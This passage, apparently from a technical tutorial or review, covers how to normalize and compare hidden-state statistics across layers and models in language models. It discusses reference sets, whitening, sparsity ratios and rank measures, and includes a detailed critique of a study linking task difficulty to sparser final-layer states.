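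The units were not the only cause of the original trend. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues tested four combinations of units and method for choosing layer and strength, all with a stricter outcome measure that compared the target concept with a control. None showed a significant trend, including the one with raw units and a fixed setting, which had a slope of 0.22 (interval −0.02 to 0.62). With both corrections the slope was 0.31, and the interval (−2.87 to 4.05) was far too wide to rule out growth. The experiment therefore supports using comparable units as one safeguard among several, but it does not show that model size has no effect.

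Normalization had a clearer effect in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026). It trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from hidden states, on OLMo-2 1B and measured how much random noise they could tolerate. In raw units, probes on late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as those on early layers at training step 36,000, and 14.7 times as much at step 10,000. But the RMS of the hidden states rose from about 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones, so the same noise was a much larger disturbance in early layers. After dividing by each layer's RMS, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, and at 8 of 37 checkpoints tolerance no longer rose steadily from early to middle to late layers.

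The remaining factor of about 2 may still not show that late layers encode information more robustly. Dividing each layer's activations by their RMS equalizes their overall size but not how their variance is spread across directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction can obscure a layer's information if it lies in low-variance directions, but barely affect it if it lies in high-variance directions. Whitening would also equalize these variances, given enough data to estimate them.

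Standardization can also make little difference. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states with and without z-scoring every coordinate and found virtually identical performance. A trained classifier can compensate for a coordinate that is ten times as large by giving it a weight one-tenth as large. Norms, cosines and fixed noise levels have no adjustable weights, so differences in scale affect them more.

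Normalizing with parameters taken from another layer can make results worse. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports how well tokens could be recovered from GPT-2's hidden states with and without the model's final normalization layer. Applying that layer raised recovery from 12.5 to 38.6 percent for the state after the last block, but lowered it from 11.6 to 7.2 percent at layer 5. Multiplying all the states by one constant left recovery practically unchanged, so scale alone did not cause these differences. The normalization layer's learned parameters suit the states it normally receives, which differ from those at layer 5.

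### Choosing the reference set

A z-score measures how unusual an input is relative to a reference set, so changing the reference set can change the score. Suppose the hard prompts in the earlier example are difficult arithmetic problems, with an average norm of 264 at layer 40. Compared with ordinary prompts on all subjects (mean 240, standard deviation 48), their z-score is 0.5. Compared with easy arithmetic problems (mean 262, standard deviation 20), it is 0.1. The first score mostly reflects that the prompts are arithmetic, while the second is closer to a measure of their difficulty.

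The reference inputs should differ from the test inputs only in the property under study. If this isn't possible, the researcher can repeat the analysis with a second plausible reference set and see whether the conclusion holds. Min and colleagues found that a general collection of instructions did not work as a reference for inputs about email or programming, so their monitor needs about 200 examples from the setting where it will run.

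To detect unreliable answers, Vazhentsev and colleagues built their reference from tokens in answers that met a correctness criterion. A large distance means that a token is unlike those in good answers. The token might just be rare in any text, so a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts its distance to a broad background set. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses one reference set of tokens from correct predictions and another from incorrect ones. A token near the first set and far from the second is more likely to be correct.

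The reference set can even be a single response. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) z-scores every coordinate over the tokens of one response, which shows where in that response a coordinate rises or falls. These scores cannot show that a coordinate is higher in one response than in another, because its scores average zero in each response, whether its original values averaged 10 or 2.

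*Shared Doubt* (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states in one language to predict whether the answers were correct, then tested them in other languages. To keep scores comparable across languages, it estimated the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from the training examples in the first language and applied them unchanged to every test set. A shift between languages therefore remains visible in the scores. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for each language would remove the shift, which helps if the shift is irrelevant but not if the researcher wants to detect it.

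Using the same inputs as both reference and test data makes unusual cases look more ordinary. Suppose nine prompts have a norm of 50 and a tenth has a norm of 60. If all ten form the reference set, their mean is 51 and their standard deviation is 3, so the tenth prompt has a z-score of 3. If its norm were 5,000, its z-score would still be 3, because the outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation. No member of a reference set of n inputs can have a z-score above √(n − 1).

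Estimating the reference on separate data solves this problem. *LLM Microscope* took its means and variances from auxiliary subsets of its datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted their distances on one part of the training data and used another part to train the model that takes those distances as input. When data are scarce, the researcher can leave out one input at a time, estimate the reference from the rest and score the input left out. Min and colleagues used this method to set an alarm threshold that should have flagged 10 percent of ordinary inputs. In their tests it flagged between 12.5 and 22 percent, which they attribute to the small calibration sample.

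Choosing a statistic and testing it on the same data creates a related bias in the other direction. Wu and colleagues searched for individual neurons that responded to a concept and measured their selectivity as a standardized difference. In one representative model, the difference was about 6 on the data used for the search but about 2 on new data, and for several concepts it fell below the level found for made-up concepts.

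### Small spreads and small samples

Dividing by σ magnifies changes at layers where the statistic hardly varies. If a layer's norm has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a change of 0.8 is a standardized change of 2. This is larger than either shift in the earlier example, although the norm has changed by only 1 percent. In a Post-norm model with fixed gains, the norm after normalization may vary so little that its z-scores mainly reflect rounding error.

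A lower limit on the denominator prevents this. If the researcher never divides by less than 2 percent of the layer's mean, the denominator in the example is 1.6 and the standardized change is 0.5. The limit is a judgement, so the researcher should set it before looking at the test data. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* adds 0.00000001 to its standard deviations, which avoids division by zero but doesn't help when a standard deviation is small and nonzero.

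Dividing by each coordinate's spread magnifies small changes in coordinates that are usually stable, which is sometimes the aim. Min and colleagues do this because they found the clearest signs of abnormal inputs in coordinates that hardly vary on normal ones. The resulting score can help detect anomalies, but it is misleading as a measure of how much a hidden state has changed overall unless the relative change is shown beside it.

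Whitening has a more serious problem with small samples because it requires many more estimates. For a hidden state of width 4,096, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct values. With 200 reference inputs, the states vary in at most 199 directions around their mean. The estimated variance in all remaining directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

A covariance estimate can be unreliable even with more samples than dimensions. Suppose 48 independent measurements each have a true variance of 1. With 200 samples, the estimated variances along different directions range from about 0.26 to 2.22. Whitening divides by the square roots of these estimates, so differences along the direction with the lowest estimate look about twice as large as they are.

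Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated covariance matrix S with a simpler one:

Σ̂ = (1 − w)S + w·v·I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the range in the example narrows to 0.63–1.61. Min and colleagues used the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses w from the data. They also whitened only the 28 to 48 layer scores of each model, which avoided whitening thousands of coordinates.

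Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first, as in the robust density method that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe, and then use a covariance estimate that limits the influence of extreme samples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that robust estimates consistently outperformed the ordinary one when few examples were available. The task was to recognize requests outside a system's known categories, so the gain may differ for other uses. If the sample is too small even for these methods, scoring coordinates separately is safer, though it ignores their correlations.

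Standardization also removes real differences in level between layers. In the worked example, the typical norm is 4.8 times as large at layer 40 as at layer 5, but after z-scoring, the reference prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both layers. Because their average z-score is 0 at every layer, it cannot show whether the hidden states grow with depth, and studying that growth requires the raw norms. Publishing m and σ for every layer lets readers recover the raw value as m + zσ. For the hard prompts at layer 40, this gives 240 + 0.5 × 48 = 264.

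## Measures that ignore scale: ratios and ranks

Per-layer standardization corrects for a layer's typical level and spread only as well as the reference set estimates them. An alternative is a measure that does not depend on scale. Scale-invariant ratios describe how a hidden state's size is distributed across its coordinates, and they do not change when every coordinate is multiplied by the same positive constant. Rank-based measures use only the order of values, usually the values of one statistic for many inputs, so they do not change under any increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms. Dividing by √d and z-scoring a statistic within a layer are also increasing transformations, so neither can change a rank-based result at that layer.

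### Four ratios for concentration

Top-k energy is the share of a vector's squared norm that comes from the k percent of coordinates largest in absolute value. For the earlier example x = (1, −1, 3, 5), the squared norm is 36 and the largest quarter of the coordinates is the single entry 5, so the top-25% energy is 25/36, or about 0.69. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on this measure to compare a model's states on easy and hard inputs.

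Hoyer sparsity compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm:

Hoyer(x) = (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1)

Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* rescales the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm to be 0 when all coordinates have the same absolute value and 1 when only one is nonzero. For x, the rescaled value is (2 − 10/6) / (2 − 1), or 0.33.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Here it is the expected difference between the absolute values of two coordinates drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the mean absolute value. For x the expected difference is 1.75 and the mean is 2.5, so the index is 0.35.

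Effective rank treats each coordinate's share of the squared norm as a probability, pᵢ = xᵢ² / Σxⱼ², and takes the exponential of the entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank equals K when K coordinates are equally large and the rest are zero. For x it is 2.22, or 0.56 after division by d. It increases as the state becomes more evenly spread, whereas the other three measures decrease.

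| Measure | x = (1, −1, 3, 5) | x written twice (d = 8) | Dense Gaussian vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k energy | 0.69 (k = 25) | 0.69 (k = 25) | 0.28 (k = 5), 0.44 (k = 10) |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gini index | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Effective rank / d | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The last column gives reference values for a vector whose d coordinates are independent Gaussian draws, where any concentration is due to chance. About 5 percent of such draws exceed 1.96 standard deviations in absolute value, and they hold about 28 percent of the sum of squares. Random numbers therefore give a top-5% energy of about 0.28, compared with 0.05 for a perfectly even vector. At width 1,536, the value varies from one random vector to another with a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so 0.35 would be well outside the Gaussian range.

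### Which ratios depend on width

The share of energy held by a fixed percentage of the largest coordinates has the same Gaussian baseline at every width, but the share held by a fixed number of them falls as width grows. In a Gaussian vector of width 1,536, the top 77 coordinates are about 5 percent of the total and hold about 28 percent of the energy. At width 8,192, the top 77 are less than 1 percent of the total and hold only about 8 percent of the energy. A researcher who compared the top 77 coordinates in two models of these widths might conclude that the narrower model was far more concentrated, even if activations were Gaussian in both.

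*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) sets out six criteria for judging sparsity measures. Each criterion describes a change to the absolute values of the coordinates and the effect that change should have on sparsity.

| Criterion | Change | Sparsity should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some size from a larger coordinate to a smaller one, keeping their order | fall |
| Scaling | Multiply every coordinate by the same positive constant | stay the same |
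| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every coordinate, unless all are equal | fall |
| Cloning | Write the whole vector twice | stay the same |
| Bill Gates | Keep enlarging a coordinate that is already large enough | rise |
| Babies | Add a coordinate equal to zero | rise |

Of the six criteria, scaling and cloning matter most here, because they deal with differences in magnitude and width. Only the Gini index met all six among the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard tested. Hoyer sparsity failed only the cloning criterion, which is why it drops from 0.33 to 0.26 in the earlier table. Hurley and Rickard call cloning an arguable requirement for some uses, and it makes no difference when every vector has the same length.

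Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proposed a measure called the PQ Index, which also meets all six criteria. In its simplest form it is

PQ Index = 1 − L1 / (√d · L2)

This equals Hoyer sparsity multiplied by (√d − 1)/√d. The two differ by 2.6 percent at width 1,536 and 1.1 percent at width 8,192. For example, a Gaussian vector's Hoyer sparsity is 0.207 at the smaller width and 0.204 at the larger. Hoyer sparsity therefore depends on width, but the effect is negligible for language models.

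A measure that passes the cloning test can still change with width in other cases. Suppose a wider model has the same coordinates as x and four more that are always zero. The effective rank is still 2.22, but after division by d it falls from 0.56 to 0.28. The undivided number counts the coordinates in use, and the divided one gives their share of the available coordinates. Both are valid, but only the share has a Gaussian baseline that stays fixed as d grows.

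### Disagreements between the ratios

Hurley and Rickard did not include top-k energy or effective rank among the fifteen measures they tested. Both measures pass the scaling test. Top-k energy also passes the cloning test if k percent of d is a whole number, and effective rank passes it once divided by d. But both can fail the Robin Hood test, for example when 0.5 is moved from the second coordinate to the first in a vector with absolute values (0, 2, 3, 5), giving (0.5, 1.5, 3, 5).

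| Measure | (0, 2, 3, 5) | (0.5, 1.5, 3, 5) | Change in sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.38 | 0.34 | falls |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.38 | falls |
| Top-50% energy | 0.89 | 0.93 | rises |
| Effective rank | 2.35 | 2.25 | rises |

The disagreement comes from squaring. Evening out the two small coordinates lowers their combined sum of squares from 4 to 2.5, so the two large coordinates hold a greater share of the energy. Hoyer and Gini also depend on the L1 norm, which stays at 10. If a transfer moves squared size instead, effective rank shows a fall in sparsity, and top-k energy never rises. Agreement among several ratios is therefore some evidence that a result doesn't depend on the choice of formula, but the ratios are not independent tests because they all describe the same coordinates.

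The name "effective rank" also covers two different quantities, one computed from a matrix's singular values and the other from a single vector's coordinates. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines the first using the entropy of the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along different directions. For a matrix of many hidden states, it estimates how many directions the states occupy together. A single hidden state forms a matrix with one column and therefore one singular value, so its effective rank in this sense is always 1.

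A paper's code may compute the coordinate version differently from its formula. Jin and colleagues give the formula with squared coordinates, but for one set of prompts they report an average effective rank of 0.67 of the width and an average top-5% energy of 0.57. With squared coordinates, a vector with that much energy in 5 percent of its coordinates can have an effective rank of at most 0.35 of its width. Averaging over very different inputs could raise this limit to about 0.5, but not to 0.67. The reported values would be possible if the calculation used absolute values instead of squares. The trend may well have the same direction under either formula, but 0.67 should not be compared with the Gaussian baseline of 0.48.

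The participation ratio, 1 / Σpᵢ², is closely related to the effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it never exceeds the effective rank and that the two are equal when K shares are equal and the rest are zero. For x, the participation ratio is 1.83 and the effective rank is 2.22. For a Gaussian vector, they are one third of d and 0.48 of d. When the coordinates average zero, the participation ratio divided by d equals 1 divided by the kurtosis, the measure of extreme values introduced in the section on width. This links the ratios to published measurements of kurtosis.

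### Dependence on the coordinate basis

Measures that ignore scale can still depend on the coordinate axes, known as the basis. For example, the earlier rotation of (6, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 3) changes Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why a random rotation brought the kurtosis of their hidden states to almost exactly 3. A random rotation gives any vector a random direction, and in many dimensions the coordinates of such a vector look like Gaussian draws. Every ratio in the first table would therefore move to its Gaussian value. Two hidden states with top-5% energies of 0.4 and 0.9 would both end up near 0.28, without any change in their lengths or the angle between them. These ratios therefore measure how closely a state lines up with a few of the model's own axes. Roy and Vetterli's matrix version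 does not depend on the axes, because rotating all the states together doesn't change the singular values.

In principle the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, since every sub-layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sub-layers. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. A study of top-k energy in such a model's residual stream would probably find almost nothing, regardless of how the model responded to difficult text.

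Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step for each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. Later evidence partly supports this explanation. According to the summary in *S2D* (2026), models trained with Adam reach an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while it stays much lower in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found much sparser activations in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that updates weight matrices as wholes. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found mixed results. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

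The optimizer cannot be the only cause. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) trained two models with the same data, initialization and optimizer (KL Shampoo), but removed the residual connections from one. After 12,000 steps, the mean excess kurtosis was 39.53 with residual connections and 0.02 without them. A zero-mean vector with an excess kurtosis of 39.5 has a participation ratio of about 2 percent of its width, compared with 33 percent for a Gaussian vector. Changing the initialization also lowered the excess kurtosis, from 186.19 to 113.51 in residual models trained for 50,000 steps. Two models of the same width can therefore differ greatly in typical concentration because of how their developers built and trained them.

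The reason to measure concentration in the model's own axes is that training may give those axes a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs, and found that in many models they favour the prediction of frequent words. When the context calls for another word, the other coordinates counteract them. This makes last-layer ratios easier to interpret, but it also creates a confound. If one group of prompts more often leads to a common next word, its last hidden states could be more concentrated for that reason alone. Matching the groups by the frequency of the predicted word would help control for this.

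### The effect of the gain

RMSNorm without a gain multiplies the whole hidden state by one number, so it doesn't change any of these ratios. The mean absolute value of its output, 0.83 for x, is 1 minus the PQ Index.

A learned gain can change the ratios. The vectors (1, −1, 3, 5) and (5, −1, 3, 1) from the first section have equal ratios, but after gains of (1, 1, 1, 2) their top-25% energies are 0.90 and 0.64. Two inputs with equal ratios before the final norm can therefore have different ratios after it.

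Gains also shift the baseline. If half the coordinates of a Gaussian vector have a gain of 1 and the other half a gain of 3, the top-5% energy rises from 0.28 to about 0.40 for practically every input. A researcher who measures after a normalization layer can account for this by multiplying Gaussian draws by the model's actual gains and computing the baseline from the result. Dividing the hidden state by the gains also works if no gain is close to zero.

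Elhage and colleagues replaced the separate gains with one shared multiplier, which makes the normalization the same in any rotated basis. Their model performed as well as before, and its outlier coordinates were still present and, if anything, more pronounced. Outliers can therefore arise without unequal gains, although unequal gains do affect any ratio taken after the normalization layer.

### Percentiles and Spearman correlation

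The ratios compare coordinates within one hidden state. Rank-based measures usually compare inputs at one layer, and can rank them by any statistic, including a ratio such as top-5% energy.

An input's within-layer percentile is the percentage of reference inputs with a lower value at that layer, with ties usually counting half. If a prompt's norm exceeds those of 138 out of 200 reference prompts, it is at the 69th percentile. The percentile needs no mean or standard deviation and does not assume a normal distribution. But all values above the reference range get the same percentile, as do all values below it. If the largest reference norm is 400, norms of 401 and 40,000 are both at the 100th percentile.

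Spearman correlation applies the same idea to the relation between two quantities. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, even if the relation is curved. In the following example, the norm rises steadily across eight prompts of increasing difficulty, except at one prompt.

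| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 50 | 400 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 |
| Rank of the norm | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The Pearson correlation is −0.40, so norms seem to fall with difficulty, but the Spearman correlation is +0.50. If the exceptional norm were 4,000 instead of 400, the Pearson correlation would be −0.41 and the Spearman correlation would not change. Without the prompt that produced this norm, both correlations are close to 1.

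Ranks protect against an unusual input, but not against an unusual coordinate. If a single coordinate with a value near 8,000 dominates the norm of every hidden state, the order of the norms is practically the order of that coordinate's values, and Spearman correlation will reflect its fluctuations. The researcher has to deal with outlier coordinates before ranking. Spearman correlation can also miss a relation that changes direction. If the norm rises from easy to medium prompts and falls again for hard ones, the correlation between norm and difficulty may be near zero.

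### The area under the ROC curve

For two groups of inputs, such as hard and easy ones, the usual rank-based measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a researcher labels every input with a value above a threshold "hard", the curve plots the share of hard inputs labelled correctly against the share of easy inputs labelled wrongly as the threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hard input has a higher value than a randomly chosen easy one, with ties counting half.

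Suppose four easy prompts have norms of 50, 52, 55 and 60, and three hard prompts have norms of 54, 58 and 61. Pairing each easy prompt with each hard one gives 12 pairs. The hard prompt has the larger norm in 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 of them, so the area under the ROC curve is 9/12 = 0.75. An area of 0.5 means neither group tends to rank higher, and an area of 0 means every hard prompt ranks below every easy one.

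The probabilities of 76 and 64 percent in the earlier example of one shift in three units are ROC areas. If both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a standardized change of δ gives an area of Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Computing the area at any layer requires neither that assumption nor a choice of units, and replacing each norm with its logarithm does not change the result.

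### Quantile normalization

Quantile normalization gives two or more sets of values the same distribution while preserving the order within each set. It sorts the values at each layer, averages the values at each rank across layers, and replaces each original value with the average for its rank. The table shows this for three prompts at two layers.

| Prompt | Layer 5 | Layer 40 | Layer 5, normalized | Layer 40, normalized |
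|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 125 | 125 |
| B | 54 | 320 | 145 | 195 |
| C | 70 | 236 | 195 | 145 |

Both layers now contain the values 125, 145 and 195. Z-scoring would have equalized their means and standard deviations, but quantile normalization also equalizes the shape of the distributions, including any skew or outliers. This is useful if the researcher considers differences in shape a nuisance, but it removes the very differences a researcher studying distribution shape would want to measure.

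The choice of sets matters for the same reason. Normalizing easy and hard prompts separately would give both groups identical distributions and erase the contrast between them, so they need to be normalized together at each layer. Applying the method to the coordinates of each hidden state would give every state the same values in a different order. Top-k energy, Hoyer sparsity, Gini and effective rank would then be constant and could not show differences in concentration.

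### What ranks lose

Ranks discard effect size. If easy prompts have norms from 50.1 to 50.4 and hard prompts have norms from 50.5 to 50.8, the ROC area is 1. It is also 1 if the easy norms run from 50 to 60 and the hard norms from 90 to 100. The midpoint of the range rises by less than 1 percent in the first case and by over 70 percent in the second.

Percentiles also stretch the middle of a distribution and compress its tails. In a normal distribution, the 50th and 60th percentiles are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, while the 89th and 99th are 1.1 standard deviations apart. Equal differences in percentile can so correspond to very different changes in the hidden state.

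Like z-scores, within-layer ranks remove any difference in absolute level between layers. But to convert percentiles back into raw values, the reader needs the reference values themselves, not just a published mean and standard deviation.

With a large enough sample, a rank difference can be statistically clear even when it is too small to matter in practice. Suppose 10,000 hard and 10,000 easy prompts give an ROC area of 0.52. If there were no real difference, the standard error of the area would be about 0.004, so the result is nearly five standard errors from 0.5 and very unlikely to be chance. But a hard prompt outranks an easy one in only 52 of 100 random pairs. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the best single threshold would classify about 51.4 percent of prompts correctly, and the standardized change would be 0.07. In the earlier example, where the standard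 deviation at layer 40 is 48, that is a shift of about 3.4.

A weak correlation can also be many standard errors from zero when the sample is large. With 10,000 inputs, a Spearman correlation of 0.10 is about ten standard errors from zero, yet the ranks of one variable account for only 1 percent of the variance in the ranks of the other. Jin and colleagues report roughly this correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B. An association that weak may be visible in averages over thousands of problems, but it is almost no help in predicting one variable from the other for a single problem.

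A large difference can look doubtful when it is measured on few prompts. An ROC area of 0.76 from 10 prompts per group is only about two standard errors from 0.5. Ranking results by p-value would place the 0.52 from the large sample far above it, although the separation was much stronger in the small sample.

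## How the choice of layer changes the conclusion

Ratios and ranks remove differences of scale, but they don't make layers interchangeable. The same measure in the same model can rise with difficulty at one layer and fall with it at another, as Jin and colleagues found in their study of top-k energy.

### Harder inputs and sparser last states

Jin and colleagues asked whether hidden states become sparser, meaning more concentrated in a few coordinates, as tasks get harder. For each prompt, they took the last layer's hidden state at the last token and computed its top-5% and top-10% energy, Hoyer sparsity, effective rank and mean absolute value. They used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to about 70 billion parameters. The prompts asked the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, because the link between difficulty and sparsity was less stable when they did.

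They varied difficulty in four ways.

| Source of difficulty | Comparison | Last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 500 maths problems in five levels (MATH-500), and 10,000 problems with scores from about 1 to 10 (DeepMath-103K) | Sparser for harder problems |
| Wrong options | Multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options | Sparser with each increase, in nearly all of 14 subjects |
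| Knowledge conflict | A context that agrees with a known fact or contradicts it | Top-5% energy about 0.06 higher with a contradiction |
| Context length | The same questions with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background | Sparser with longer backgrounds |

Extra options and extra background make a question harder, but they also make the prompt longer, so the results for these two comparisons could reflect length rather than difficulty. A control prompt with the same amount of added text but an easy question would separate the two explanations.

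Length is a poor explanation for the knowledge conflict results, because the paired contexts differ by only a word or two. For example, one altered definition of an equation replaces "two" expressions with "9". In another test, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shortest context had the sparsest states. Average top-5% energy was 0.76 when a single unrelated word preceded a question, such as one about the colour of mangoes, and 0.57 when a true sentence on a related subject preceded it. The question was the same in both cases, so this result reflects unusual input more than difficulty. Jin and colleagues treat both unusual input and difficulty as forms of distance from the training data.

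### Opposite signs at two layers

To justify their use of the last layer, Jin and colleagues compared it with layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. The table gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation between problem difficulty and each of three measures on DeepMath-103K.

| Model and layer | L1 norm | Top-5% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last | −0.076 / −0.104 | 0.129 / 0.103 | −0.126 / −0.083 |
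| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last | −0.384 / −0.378 | 0.271 / 0.234 | −0.135 / −0.086 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | 0.027 / 0.105 | −0.072 / −0.116 | 0.052 / 0.102 |

At the last layer, harder problems have sparser states on all three measures. At layer 8, they have denser states on all three, so a researcher who examined only that layer would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Jin and colleagues describe the trends at layer 8 as much weaker. The Pearson correlations for top-5% energy support this, but the rank correlations support it less. For effective rank, the Spearman correlation is larger in absolute value at layer 8 (0.102) than at the last layer (−0.086). The correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy is also slightly stronger at layer 8 (−0.116) than at the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B (0.103). With 10,000 problems, the sample size they give for DeepMath-103K, chance produces correlations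 of about 0.01, so the reversal in sign at layer 8 is too large to dismiss as noise around zero.

They expect the effect in the last layer because the model's final adaptation to a problem should be most visible near the output. Curves across all layers support this for context length. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the curves for different lengths stay close together through the intermediate layers and separate sharply at the end. For problem difficulty, however, the comparison covers only 2 of the 28 layers in one model, so the relation could change sign once or several times between them.

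A rogue dimension can also flatten the curve in the middle of a network. If one dominates the last token's state there, top-5% energy stays close to 1 and can hardly change with difficulty. Researchers can check for this by looking at the level of the curve as well as the gap between conditions, and by repeating the calculation without any rogue dimensions.

### Averages over levels and single problems

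On MATH-500, Jin and colleagues report correlations between difficulty and sparsity above 0.89 in absolute value for Qwen2.5-7B. These are far higher than the 0.271 for DeepMath-103K, probably because the MATH-500 correlations are calculated from the averages of five difficulty levels, while those for DeepMath-103K are calculated from individual problems.

Averaging raises a correlation because it cancels the variation between problems of the same difficulty. Suppose sparsity rises linearly with difficulty, the levels are equally large, and the correlation over single problems is r. With n problems per level, the correlation over level averages is then about

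r_avg = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

MATH-500 averages 100 problems per level. With r = 0.20 and n = 100, the formula gives 0.90. A correlation of 0.2 over single problems would therefore produce a correlation of 0.9 over the five level averages, so the two sets of results may describe equally strong relations.

Five averages are also weak evidence. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so 0.89 is barely significant. The 10,000 problems of DeepMath-103K give much better evidence that a relation exists. For Qwen2.5-7B, Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ on that dataset. But at this sample size, a correlation of about 0.23, which accounts for only 5 percent of the variance, is enough to produce such a p-value.

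A more practical way to judge these correlations is to calculate how often the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the higher top-5% energy. If difficulty and energy are both normally distributed, the probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Model and layer | Pearson correlation | Variance accounted for | Harder problem has higher top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last | 0.271 | 7.3 percent | 59 percent of pairs |
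| Qwen2.5-3B, last | 0.129 | 1.7 percent | 54 percent of pairs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | 0.5 percent | 48 percent of pairs |

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual examples, but their proposed application depends on individual scores. They sort worked examples by top-k energy and add to the prompt those that resemble the new problem in both meaning and sparsity. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, this method solved 76.6 percent of the problems, compared with 75.2 percent for Auto-CoT, an existing way of choosing examples. The difference is 7 problems out of 500, and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. Running the method with scores from layer 8 would test whether using the last layer matters.

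### What the last layer might be showing

The last layer differs from the others in ways unrelated to difficulty, and one of these is the final norm. Jin and colleagues define the last hidden state as the output of the final layer in the residual stream, which suggests a state before the final norm, but their equations omit normalization altogether. If their code took the last entry of the `hidden_states` tuple, that entry may already have passed through the norm.

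The final norm's gains can change top-k energy. If only the last point in a curve across layers is measured after that norm, a gap between conditions could open there without any contribution from the last block. If the curves already separate a few layers earlier, the final norm cannot fully explain the gap.

The published numbers can help determine whether the states were taken before or after the final norm. For the mango-type questions with a related sentence, the average L1 norm in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 5,067. This model has a width of 1,536, so RMSNorm without gains gives every state an L2 norm of 39.2. A vector with that L2 norm and a top-5% energy of 0.57 can have an L1 norm of at most about 1,240. If the states had passed through the final norm, at least one gain would therefore have to exceed 4. Anyone with the model's weights can check this. If no gain is that large, the states came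 from before the norm, but if one is, they could have come from before or after it.

Where the states are read also matters for the L1 norm. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the L1 norm has the strongest correlation with difficulty, at −0.384. If the states were read before the final norm, some of that correlation may come from their overall size shrinking as difficulty rises, which the ratios don't measure.

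The last hidden state is also hard to interpret because it is close to the output and changes whenever the likely next token changes. Harder problems may lead to different opening words, or to several answers with similar scores. Comparing easy and hard problems with the same predicted next token would show how much of the effect remains.

The effective ranks in this study are also questionable. The previous section showed that an average of 0.67 is incompatible with the stated formula when top-5% energy is 0.57. The mismatch is larger for the prompts that began with an unrelated word. Their top-5% energy of 0.76 allows an effective rank of at most 0.18 of the width for one vector and 0.30 for an average, but the reported value is 0.60. For the related sentences, the reported effective rank and top-10% energy are both 0.6715, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. These problems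 don't affect the main comparison, because the top-5% energies don't depend on the effective-rank calculation.

### The proposed origin in training

Jin and colleagues argue that the pattern results from training. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The easy questions came from the training data, while the medium and hard ones required the model to combine facts by rules. Only the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, had consistently sparser states on harder questions. After 1,500 steps, its average top-5% energy was 0.303 on easy questions, 0.305 on medium ones and 0.308 on hard ones.

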